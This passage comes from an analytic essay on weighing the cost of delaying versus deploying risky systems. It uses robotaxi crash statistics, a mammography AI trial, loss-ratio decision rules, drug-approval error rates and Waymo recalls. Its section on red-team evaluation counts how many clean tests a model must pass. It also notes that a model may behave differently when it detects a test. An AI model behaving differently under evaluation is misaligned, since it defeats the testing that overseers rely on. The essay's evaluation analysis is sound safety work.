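If u is smaller than d, the fleet adds crashes even though it is safer per mile. In the earlier example, which Zipper also uses, cars that are 20% safer increase total driving by 30%. Their crash rate is 80% of the human rate, but only 77% of their miles replace human ones, so total crashes rise.

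Empty cars also add extra miles, as new trips do. Koopman told Zipper that around half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. If the same is true of the example fleet, and its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves straight to their destinations, then u is 0.5. The fleet has half the human crash rate, so d is also 0.5. It would therefore prevent no crashes, and the estimate of 10 for each year of waiting would fall to zero. If the passengers would otherwise have taken ordinary taxis, u would be higher, because taxis also drive empty between fares.

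Based on Waymo's record on serious crashes, d is about 0.05, or 0.15 at the cautious end of the interval. Even at 0.15, the fleet would reduce these crashes if more than 15% of its miles replaced human driving. Extra travel is therefore a weak objection to releasing cars that are many times safer than people, though it is a serious one when they are only slightly safer.

The formula includes only harm, so a regulator has to separately record the useful trips people miss during the delay. Streetsblog California's *U.S. Should Scale Autonomous Vehicles Thoughtfully, Not Slam the Brakes* (2026) mentions older people, people with disabilities, night-shift workers and neighbourhoods with little public transport.

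### When a cheaper measure lowers the cost of waiting

Zipper lists several cheaper ways to reduce crashes, including speed cameras, roundabouts, narrower lanes, and devices that stop cars from speeding. Helsinki and Oslo, which have no robotaxis, have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death. City leaders credited changes such as lower speed limits, wider pavements and stricter enforcement.

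Such measures weaken the case for the fleet only if the city will adopt them. Suppose it will install speed cameras with or without the fleet, and they will cut crashes by human drivers by 20%. Human drivers would then have about 17 serious crashes over the fleet's 100 million miles instead of 21. If the fleet's own crashes stay at 10.5, and all its miles replace miles driven by humans, each year of waiting would lead to about 6 additional serious crashes instead of 10.

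If the cameras are only an idea in an opinion article, human drivers will go on having 21 crashes, and waiting will still lead to about 10 more crashes than deploying. A council can't reduce the harm from refusing one remedy by pointing to another that it doesn't plan to adopt.

The answer changes again if the city can choose only the cameras or the fleet, perhaps because both need the same staff. Cameras that cut crashes by 20% across the whole city would prevent 42 of its 210 serious crashes a year, four times as many as the fleet would. The city should choose the cameras, and refusing the fleet would cause no net increase in serious crashes.

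A city can usually improve its roads and allow driverless cars, since the company pays for its own cars, and Zipper agrees that one doesn't rule out the other. He worries that politicians will postpone unpopular road changes in the hope that driverless cars will make them unnecessary. A regulator who has evidence of this should count the lost road improvements against the fleet. Without such evidence, the better response to his worry is to go ahead with road improvements such as roundabouts.

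### A trial that measured the alternative

Researchers can estimate r much more directly if they can randomly assign people to the new system or the existing one. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for software that reads mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*) reports the final results.

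The trial reported in AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* included 105,934 women aged 40 to 74. For about half of the women, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For the other half, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Sweden.

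The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues define as cancers missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This measures benefit better than the number of cancers screening finds, because a more sensitive test may also find slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone.

Women in the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers. However, the trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse than the usual method, and a 12% difference can easily arise by chance when the cancers are so rare. If 1.8 of every 1,000 women have an interval cancer after ordinary screening, a group of 53,000 would have about 95, and 12% fewer would be 84. The 95% confidence interval for the change would run from about 34% fewer to 18% more.

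For a national programme that screens 500,000 women a year, H would be 900 interval cancers. If the software would be used for every woman, s is 1, and with r at 12%, it would prevent about 108 interval cancers for each year that it was in use instead of delayed. The uncertainty range runs from 310 cancers prevented to 160 added. A health service can therefore report that waiting would probably lead to more interval cancers than deploying, and give this range to show how uncertain the estimate is.

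The trial gives firmer support for other benefits. Screening with AI detected a larger share of cancers than ordinary reading, which detected 73.8%, according to epocrates, a medical reference site. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Both methods cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced reading work by 44%, according to Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical’s Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers by 12% in Landmark Trial*. The programme in the example needs a million readings a year, so for each year of delay, radiologists, who are in short supply, would have to do about 440,000 more readings than they would with AI.

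These figures apply to the software version used in the trial and to countries where two radiologists normally read each scan. Where only one does, the software would replace a different practice, so both r and the saving in work could differ.

A similar trial of robotaxis is possible in principle. A ride-hailing company could assign willing passengers at random to a driverless car or a human driver and compare the crashes. But showing that the driverless fleet has half the human rate of serious crashes would take roughly 100 million miles in each group, including the empty miles between passengers. The trial also wouldn't measure how many new trips the service creates. A city could measure that by choosing by lottery which neighbourhoods get the service first.

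### Checking an estimate for mistakes

An official who receives an estimate of the cost of waiting, from a company or from its opponents, can check it for these common mistakes:

- The cars may not stand idle if the city refuses them. If the company sends the same 500 cars to another city, they will prevent crashes there. The first city still loses the benefit, but the country as a whole may lose little.
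- The delay may be shorter than it looks. Washington's bill would have opened the way for driverless taxis by 2028, so rejecting it in 2026 costs little until the date when service would really have begun.
- Human driving may become safer in the meantime. If crashes fall by 4% a year, ten years of human driving will include about 16% fewer than ten years at today's rate.
- The estimate may count the same crash twice. An analyst who applies the rate for crashed vehicles to every mile driven in the country could claim to prevent 10.5 million crashes a year, when police recorded only 5.9 million. This matters little for a small fleet, whose cars mostly collide with other people's.
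- The benefit may belong to a better system that doesn't exist yet. A fleet that is 10% safer on release would prevent 2 of the 21 serious crashes in its first year, even if its makers expect to prevent 19 of them a decade later. The same mistake is tempting with advanced AI, where much of the promised benefit depends on systems that nobody has built. Later improvements belong in the estimate only for the years in which they are likely to arrive, and only if they would arrive later without the release.

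## Weighing the risk of deploying against the cost of waiting

The regulator now has an estimate of what would be lost by waiting and a much less complete estimate of the risk of release. Decision theory offers a simple way to combine them, using only the probability that the system is unsafe and how serious it would be to release an unsafe system compared with delaying a safe one.

### The loss-ratio rule

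The loss ratio, L, is the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Let p be the probability that the system is unsafe. Releasing it has the lower expected cost when

p × (cost of unsafe release) ≤ (1 − p) × (cost of needless delay)

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) and by the cost of an unsafe release gives

p / (1 − p) ≤ 1/L

The left side is the odds that the system is unsafe. If an unsafe release does 100 times as much harm as a needless delay, the regulator should release the system only when those odds are 1 to 100 or lower, a probability of about 1%.

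The example fleet would have either 5 or 30 serious crashes a year, compared with 21 for human drivers. Releasing the dangerous version would add 9 crashes a year, while refusing the safe version would fail to prevent 16. The loss ratio is therefore 9/16, or about 0.56, and the regulator should release the fleet unless the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 64%. If the regulator would withdraw a dangerous fleet after one year but a refusal would last three years, the losses become 9 and 48 crashes, and the limit rises to 84%.

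Those limits look lenient because the calculation counts every crash equally and includes only ordinary crashes. The rule can't settle whether that is right, so someone has to decide. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a robot that must either act on its own reading of a scene or fall back on a cautious default. The best policy was to fall back often when an error was penalized 20 times as heavily as falling back, and to act every time when the penalty for errors was low. The choice of threshold affected the results far more than the method of measuring the robot's confidence, but users had to set the penalties themselves.

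### How many clean tests a loss ratio of 100 requires

In a red-team evaluation, testers try to provoke an AI model into producing harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the loss-ratio rule to calculate how many tests a model must pass without a single harmful output.

Kaur compares an unsafe model, which produces harmful output in a proportion h of tests, with an acceptable one that does so half as often. Each clean test is slightly more likely to come from the acceptable model, so it multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − h)/(1 − h/2). If the odds start out even and L is 100, the clean tests have to reduce them to 1 in 100, which requires

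n ≥ ln(1/100) / ln[(1 − h)/(1 − h/2)]

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is enough for the first row, but less than a quarter of what the second row requires.

People who disagree about the loss ratio may disagree less about how many tests are needed. Raising L from 100 to 1,000 increases the number of tests in the first row only from 915 to 1,372, whereas a harm that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many tests. The starting odds matter about as much as the loss ratio. If earlier evidence makes it 9 to 1 that the model is acceptable, 478 clean tests are enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats such starting odds as "pre-study information" in its draft guidance on Bayesian drug trials.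 *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) prefers this to calling them a subjective belief because it directs attention to the evidence behind them.

If the regulator required 915 clean tests, it would reject nearly every model that deserved approval, because Kaur's acceptable model still produces harmful output once in 200 tests and has only about a 1% chance of getting through 915 without one. The regulator can avoid this by keeping a running score of the odds that the model is unsafe. In the first row, each harmful output doubles those odds, and every 138 clean tests halve them. An acceptable model would then need about 3,000 tests on average to bring the odds down to 1 in 100, while an unsafe one would have at most a 1% chance of ever reaching that level.

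The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but developers often write many prompts from one template. If the prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's rough correction raises the number of prompts needed from 915 to about 1,740. However many prompts developers use, users may still ask for things the testers didn't try, and a model may still behave differently when it detects a test.

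Skilled testers can provide stronger evidence of safety than a longer list of prompts. Kaur supposes that a skilled team would break an unsafe model in 90% of its campaigns and an acceptable one in 10%. Each campaign that fails to break the model then divides the odds that it is unsafe by nine, so three independent failures are enough for a loss ratio of 100. These percentages are illustrative, and a developer could measure the 90% figure only by letting the team attack a model already known to be unsafe.

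### The same rule in drug approval

Drug regulators usually limit the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5%, whatever the disease. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) notes that more than 60 years ago statisticians proposed weighing this error against the error of rejecting an effective drug, but that drug developers did not use the idea until recently.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated the error rate that would minimise total harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the standard. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the standard.

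*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version, has slightly different results but shows how the method works. It scores a disease's harm from 0 to 1, based on deaths and disability among patients. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, while the side effects of an ineffective drug score 0.07. The loss ratio is therefore 0.07/0.71, or about 0.1, for pancreatic cancer and 1.4 for prostate cancer. If a drug had even odds of working before the trial, a regulator following the rule would approve it for pancreatic cancer even if the trial left it ten times more likely to be ineffective than effective. A prostate cancer drug would have to be more likely to work than not after the trial.

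The method also sets the size of the trial, because a larger trial takes longer and delays an effective drug for everyone outside it. The best trial for pancreatic cancer has 1,027 patients in each group, compared with 2,414 for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated that the 2.5% standard would suit a disease with a score of only 0.02 to 0.04, which is about equal to or below the score of the mildest of the 25 leading causes of death they studied.

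Their 28% error rate for pancreatic cancer depends on the generous assumption that rejecting an effective drug does as much harm as the disease itself, as if the drug would have cured it. If the drug would remove only a tenth of that harm, the score falls to about 0.07 and the loss ratio rises to 1. The closest match in their results is a form of viral pneumonia with the same score and a similar number of patients, and its best error rate is 4.5%. A looser standard for deadly, untreated diseases still makes sense, but 28% may be far too loose.

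Lowering the standard can also change what companies submit. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and an approved drug earns $1 billion. If 28% of useless drugs pass, a company can expect $280 million in revenue from testing one, so the regulator will see many more useless drugs and the starting odds will no longer be even. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) recommends an error rate of about a quarter of the ratio of the trial's cost to the drug's revenue, or 1.25% in this example. An easy test for driverless cars could similarly attract companies with worse software.

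### The break-even chance of a fleet-wide failure

The loss ratio of 0.56 for the example fleet left out the possibility that all its cars might fail together. Suppose the regulator is now satisfied with the fleet's ordinary driving and accepts the earlier estimate that each year of use prevents about 10 serious crashes. For simplicity, suppose each of those crashes would have seriously harmed one person. If a fleet-wide failure would seriously harm 1,000 people and has a probability q each year, release does more good than harm when

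q × 1,000 < 10, so q < 1%

The loss-ratio rule gives the same answer. In a year with a failure, releasing the fleet harms 990 more people than refusing it. In a year without one, refusing it harms 10 more. The loss ratio is 99, so the highest acceptable probability is 1 in 100. Ordinary crashes alone gave a ratio below 1, which shows how much a single rare event can change the decision.

The driving record can't show whether q is below 1%, because six years without a fleet-wide failure are still consistent with a rate of one every two years. An official who believes q is 0.2% should release the fleet, while one who believes it is 3% should refuse, and the record fits both beliefs.

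Limiting the size of the failure can resolve the disagreement, as the table shows.

| Most people one failure could harm | Break-even rate of failure | Failure-free years needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 years | 300 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 years | 30 |
| 20 | 1 in 2 years | 6 |

Dividing the fleet into separate groups of 40 cars, with half of each group on the road, would limit any one failure to about 20 people. The six-year record would then be just long enough, and both officials could approve the fleet without agreeing on the probability.

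A larger fleet would have the same break-even rate of 1% a year, because twice as many cars would prevent twice as many crashes, but a failure could also harm twice as many people. The rate would be lower for anyone who thinks 1,000 injuries in one hour are worse than 1,000 separate ones. If they count the disaster as ten times worse, the break-even rate would fall to 0.1% a year.

### When waiting is worth more than it costs

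A regulator can release a system, refuse it forever, or wait. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 why it can be worth waiting before an irreversible decision. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the argument with a tract of wilderness that its owner can develop now or later but can't restore after building on it.

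The argument applies equally to a system that nobody could withdraw after release. Suppose it would prevent 10 serious injuries in its first year. In later years it would prevent another 100 if it is sound, which has a probability of 80%, and cause 300 if it is not. The expected result of releasing it now is

10 + (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 300) = 30 injuries prevented

A regulator using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would compare 30 with zero and approve the system. But if a year of research would reveal whether the system is sound, the regulator could wait, release it only if it is sound, and expect to prevent 0.8 × 100 = 80 injuries.

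The option value of waiting is the gain from being able to decide after learning more. If B is the benefit in later years,

option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

where E means the expected value. The first term is 80. The second is what the regulator could expect by deciding in advance, which is 80 − 60 = 20. The option value is therefore 60, and waiting is the better choice because it gives up only 10. Fisher shows that this value can never be negative, since a person who learns more can always make the choice they would have made anyway.

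Either of two small changes to the example reverses the conclusion. If the regulator would learn nothing from the year of research, waiting would prevent an expected 20 injuries and immediate release would prevent 30. If the regulator could withdraw an unsound system after the first year, before it did the later harm, immediate release would prevent 90 injuries and waiting 80. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the first of these points about environmental decisions, where delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. It also warns that both choices can be irreversible. Postponing action on climate change avoids unrecoverable spending, but the warming in the meantime may be permanent. Injuries on the roads while a regulator waits may be permanent too.

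Option value may also matter less in practice than simpler questions. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified conserving more land, but influenced the decision much less than the ordinary problem of estimating the forest's value.

### When using a system teaches more than waiting

Economists have applied the same reasoning to AI and reached opposing conclusions. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that society should adopt a risky technology gradually if people can learn about the dangers over time. Changing course is easier before many industries depend on the technology, as Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains.

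Gans (2025) argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that the choice between deploying and waiting depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they can learn only by observing a technology in use, waiting delays both that learning and the technology's benefits, so faster adoption is generally better. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

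Either waiting or deploying can be right, depending on the harm. Waiting is better when a mistaken release could not be undone, useful information will arrive without deployment, and that information is worth more than the benefit lost by waiting. Deploying is better when only use will reveal the harm and the regulator can stop the harm before it becomes severe.

The case for deploying robotaxis is strong when the risk is ordinary crashes, because a city can measure the crash rate as the cars drive and can take them off the road. A city could instead wait and learn from Phoenix or San Francisco, but if every city waited, nobody would learn anything. Waiting would also teach a city little about the risk of a fleet-wide failure. If a similar fleet elsewhere completed a seventh year without one, the upper bound on the chance of such a failure would fall only from 50% to 43% a year, and the city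 would have had about 10 additional serious crashes by waiting.

The choice is difficult when only use would reveal an irreversible harm, because waiting provides no information about it and full release could reveal it too late. A limited trial can help. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that regulators first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar case for companies deciding whether to buy AI, since they can learn from a pilot before committing. But a trial provides evidence about a catastrophe only if the danger would appear on a small scale.

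### Is it wrong to add up the harms?

All these calculations treat a crash the fleet causes as equal to one it could have prevented. Many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, which is why a doctor may not kill one patient to save two others. On this view, the regulator can't excuse the injuries a fleet causes by pointing to those it prevents.

The best reply is that the regulator's role is the same in both cases. It licenses human drivers, who injure people, and it may license a fleet that injures fewer. Anyone who still thinks the fleet's crashes are worse can give them more weight. If the fleet has 5 serious crashes where human drivers would have 21, release remains the better choice unless each fleet crash counts for more than 4.2 human ones. For a fleet with half the human crash rate, release stops being the better choice once the weight exceeds 2. The extra weight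 therefore matters most for systems that are only slightly safer than human drivers. The company is still responsible for the crashes its cars cause.

The public may judge autonomous vehicles more harshly than this arithmetic implies. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman expects people to judge each crash by whether they would have avoided it themselves, and to give no credit for crashes that never happened. He describes an incident in which another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. An attentive human might also have hit her, but would have known she was there. Koopman predicts this kind of reaction without arguing that it is right, though in this case people would be objecting to a real defect.

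Another objection concerns who gains and who bears the risk. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that adding up benefits and harms can set small benefits for many patients against devastating harm to a few. The patients in their example at least stand to gain from the drug, but a robotaxi company collects the fares while people who never ride in its cars share the danger. A regulator can respond by applying the condition against shifting risk onto pedestrians and other vulnerable groups, and by making the company compensate anyone its cars injure. Compensation does little to make up for a death, so it can't replace that condition.

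Consent is harder to deal with, because driverless cars put pedestrians at risk as well as the passengers who choose to ride in them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. In his view, that right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the person's own advantage, not just to the advantage of society as a whole.

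Requiring every pedestrian's consent would give each of them a veto, and nobody asks them to consent to human drivers either. Hansson's condition avoids the veto, and a fleet that made walking safer could meet it. In *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots* (2017), Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard go further. They argue that selling driverless cars is unethical until they are safer than human drivers, but once the cars pose less risk to third parties, they think human driving becomes hard to justify. Waymo's record of 93% fewer pedestrian injuries than its human benchmark suggests that some fleets may already have reached that point on the streets where they operate.

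That reply works only after someone has collected the evidence. The first pedestrians to encounter a new fleet face a risk that nobody has measured, mostly for the benefit of people who will use the streets later. Patients in a drug trial face a similar risk, but they agree to it beforehand and can leave. An elected council can consent for a city, which is weaker than individual consent but gives residents a way to object. The council can also keep the first trial small, require safety drivers in the cars, and end the trial if the early results are bad.

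## Releasing in stages and re-checking after each change

Staged release means widening a system's use step by step, where each step depends on how the system performed in the last one. It lets a regulator collect evidence while only a few people face the risk.

### How much risk the next stage carries

After n miles without a serious crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is 3/n per mile, by the rule of three. Driving another m miles at that rate would produce 3m/n crashes on average. If the true rate is within this bound, the expected number of crashes is at most 0.3 in a next stage a tenth as long as the record so far (m = n/10), and at most 3 in a stage as long as the record (m = n).

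Suppose the example fleet has driven 10 million miles without a serious crash. That is too few miles to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

| Next stage | Expected serious crashes at the bound | Expected with human drivers | Upper bound after a clean stage, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 0.3 | 0.21 | 27 |
| 10 million miles | 3 | 2.1 | 15 |

Doubling the fleet's 10-million-mile record in one stage would add only about one serious crash to the number human drivers would have had, even if the fleet's crash rate is at the current upper bound of 30 per 100 million miles. If the stage passes without a serious crash, the bound falls to 15, below the human rate of 21. Extending the record by only a tenth would add less than a tenth of a crash but barely lower the bound. The fleet would then need 25 such stages to get from 10 million miles to 100 million,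 compared with four if it doubled its record each time. If each review took a month, reviews alone would take about two years on the slower schedule.

A crash during a stage doesn't prove the fleet is dangerous. A fleet with a true rate of 5 serious crashes per 100 million miles has a 39% chance of at least one in the longer stage. One crash in 20 million miles would put the bound at 24 per 100 million, slightly above the human rate, so the regulator could keep the fleet at its current size and collect more miles before deciding.

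This arithmetic applies to ordinary crashes. A small stage helps against a fleet-wide failure mainly because a bad update released to 200 cars can affect only those cars.

### Building confidence from past operation

The 3m/n figure describes the worst fleet still consistent with the record, so it is not a forecast. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini developed a refinement, which they call confidence bootstrapping, that does give a forecast. Salako and Muhammad describe it as tying each stage of deployment to a cautious estimate of the chance of operating for a limited future period without a failure.

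The idea is easiest to see for a single fault that the software may or may not contain. Let θ be the engineers' confidence, before release, that the fault is absent. If it is present, it causes crashes at a rate of λ per mile. After n clean miles, the probability of a crash from this fault in the next m miles is

(1 − θ)e<sup>−λn</sup>(1 − e<sup>−λm</sup>) / [θ + (1 − θ)e<sup>−λn</sup>]

Nobody knows λ, so the assessor uses the value that makes this probability largest. A fault that caused frequent crashes would already have shown up, and one that caused them very rarely would probably stay hidden through the next stage too. The worst value is in between, at roughly one crash every n miles.

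| Next stage | Highest chance of a crash if θ = 90% | Highest chance of a crash if θ = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| m = n/10 | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| m = n | 2.6% | 17% |

By comparison, a fleet whose crash rate equals the rule-of-three bound would have a 26% chance of a crash in the short stage and a 95% chance in the long one. The refinement gives much lower figures because it takes into account the engineers' earlier confidence, so those figures are only as reliable as the grounds for that confidence.

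The limit on the risk depends on the ratio of m to n. It falls with each clean stage if the stages stay the same length. If each stage doubles the fleet's record, the limit stays at 2.6% per stage for θ = 90%, but the total risk over all future stages cannot exceed 10%, the initial chance that the fault was present.

### When old evidence stops counting

Both calculations assume that future driving will resemble past driving. That assumption fails when the cars get new software, enter a new city or encounter different weather, or when other people start to drive differently around them.

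For example, Waymo's cars could slow down but fail to stop when they detected a lane on a faster road that might be too flooded to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Millions of miles on dry roads could not have revealed this. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it restricted the weather in which the cars could operate and updated their maps. Every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA. A month later, SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

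Extra test miles can provide less evidence than they seem to, even when nothing has visibly changed. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor suspects that test results are not independent, perhaps because the tests keep repeating similar conditions. In one of its examples, a growing run of clean tests eventually lowers a cautious assessor's confidence. In another, the software may be fault-free, so confidence keeps rising but levels off below certainty. The formula for that case gives a ceiling of about 91% when the prior chance that the software is fault-free is 50% and the doubt about independence is 5%.

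A company can keep using part of its record after a change if it can show that the new version is at most k times as dangerous as the old one. The upper bound on the crash rate then rises from 3/n to 3k/n. With k = 2, the next stage should be half as long to carry the same risk. The company should have to argue for the value of k, because it knows what it changed and can replay recorded traffic, run simulations and test on closed courses. Someone independent should check the argument, and the old miles should not count unless it is convincing.

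The value of k can also differ between hazards. When a car moves from Phoenix to Denver, most of the evidence about its brakes still applies, but there is no evidence from Phoenix about how it handles snow. The August 2025 update that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses may have left most of their driving unchanged or improved it, but no one could have justified a small k for their behaviour around buses.

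Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to identify the cause of any new safety problem. The plan that the California Public Utilities Commission approved in August 2026 covered both a larger service area and Waymo's new Ojai vehicle. If crashes increased afterwards, investigators would have to work out whether the new streets or the new vehicle was the cause.

### The school-bus fix

NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus while students were getting off. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles that July and were adding about two million a week. NHTSA treated this mileage as a reason for concern, because with so much driving there had probably been similar incidents before.

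Waymo's later recall filing with NHTSA gives the company's timeline. The faulty release was in broad use by mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case, in which a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove past. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal release schedule, and the cars received it in steps between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault.

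That explanation may not cover every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) describes six incidents the city's schools had reported since May, which suggests at least one came before the August release. In Austin, the school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked the company to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo's safety chief told KSAT, in *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), that the update had already made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

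At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, within the hours the district had asked Waymo to avoid, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

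The human drivers' behaviour supports Waymo's claim that people are a poor standard here, but it doesn't show that the fix was adequate. The software had stopped the car and sent a sensible question, but the person who was supposed to be the safeguard failed. An engineer who checked only whether the original software fault was gone would have missed this case.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, notes that the total is confidential and that opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed. Without the total, outsiders can't calculate how the rate changed. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the year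 after it, 60% would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell by three-quarters. Children would still face a failure that the company had reported as fixed.

Counting school-bus errors directly could have quickly shown whether the fix worked, whereas Waymo's injury statistics could have stayed excellent even if the errors continued. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, according to Education Week (2026). Suppose there are 2,000 a week and the cars got one in 1,000 wrong before the fix. Then 3,000 encounters without an error, or about ten days of driving, would rule out the old error rate with 95% confidence. Fifteen weeks without an error would establish a tenfold improvement at the same confidence level.

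### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's freeway failures began in Phoenix, where one car drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026 and five did the same on 19 April, according to the July filing with NHTSA. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and the company restricted freeway driving again the next day. It recalled 3,871 vehicles, began updating their software on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

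The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Even so, eight closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies. The California DMV's freeway ban took effect two days later, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

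On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed lanes. Waymo was still developing a remedy and had stopped all freeway driving in the meantime, The Straits Times reports. The other concerned police hand signals, after the collision in May in which a car lost sight of the officer who had stopped it. Waymo had already finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

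A software recall can come after the repair. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that federal law requires a company to report a safety defect even if it has already fixed it. The recall creates a public record but doesn't necessarily take any cars off the road.

None of the freeway incidents caused a collision, and Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Even if it included them, the danger could be too small to notice in the average. Eleven incidents in 40 days is a rate of about 100 a year. If one in 100 seriously injured a road worker, the fleet would have one more serious crash a year. At its present mileage and crash rate, Waymo has about two a year, while the human benchmark implies about 44. With three a year, the fleet would still have over 90% fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, but road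 workers would face a new risk that the company could prevent.

A single collision revealed the hand-signal fault, and the exact sequence that triggers it may be so rare that it hardly affects the average. Correcting it was still worthwhile because officers direct traffic at accidents and fires, where a car that forgets an instruction could do serious harm. A good average can justify keeping the fleet on the road while engineers correct such a fault, but not leaving it uncorrected.

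### Approving a range of changes in advance

American regulators usually examine an update to driverless software only after something has gone wrong. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan along with the device, and can later make the changes it covers without applying again each time. Under the agency's guidance for AI devices, each plan must contain:

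- a description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the agency to assess, including whether the software will make them automatically and whether every device will receive the same ones
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it against stated acceptance criteria, and deliver and monitor the update
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls those risks

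For example, a company that makes software for reading mammograms might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The protocol could require that, on a reserved set of scans, the new version find at least as many cancers as the current one and raise no more false alarms. If the company wanted the software to diagnose a different disease, it would have to submit a new application.

The acceptance test needs a fixed point of comparison. If the reserved set contains 1,000 cancers and the software finds 80% of them, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. An update that lowered the true detection rate by one point could easily pass. After five such updates, each compared only with the version before it, the software could be finding 75% of cancers. Comparing every version with the one the agency originally approved would make this drift much easier to detect.

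A similar plan for driverless cars could cover small additions to the map or adjustments to following distance. It would work less well for a change to how the software predicts other people's movements. Testers can run new mammogram software on an old scan and compare its answer with the known diagnosis, because the answer doesn't alter the scan. But when new driving software makes a car brake earlier, the cars behind it react, so a recording of past traffic no longer shows what would happen. A protocol that tested only the accuracy of the new predictions could also have passed the update behind the school-bus fault. A plan for cars should therefore require tests of the whole vehicle's behaviour.

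### The working parts of a stage gate

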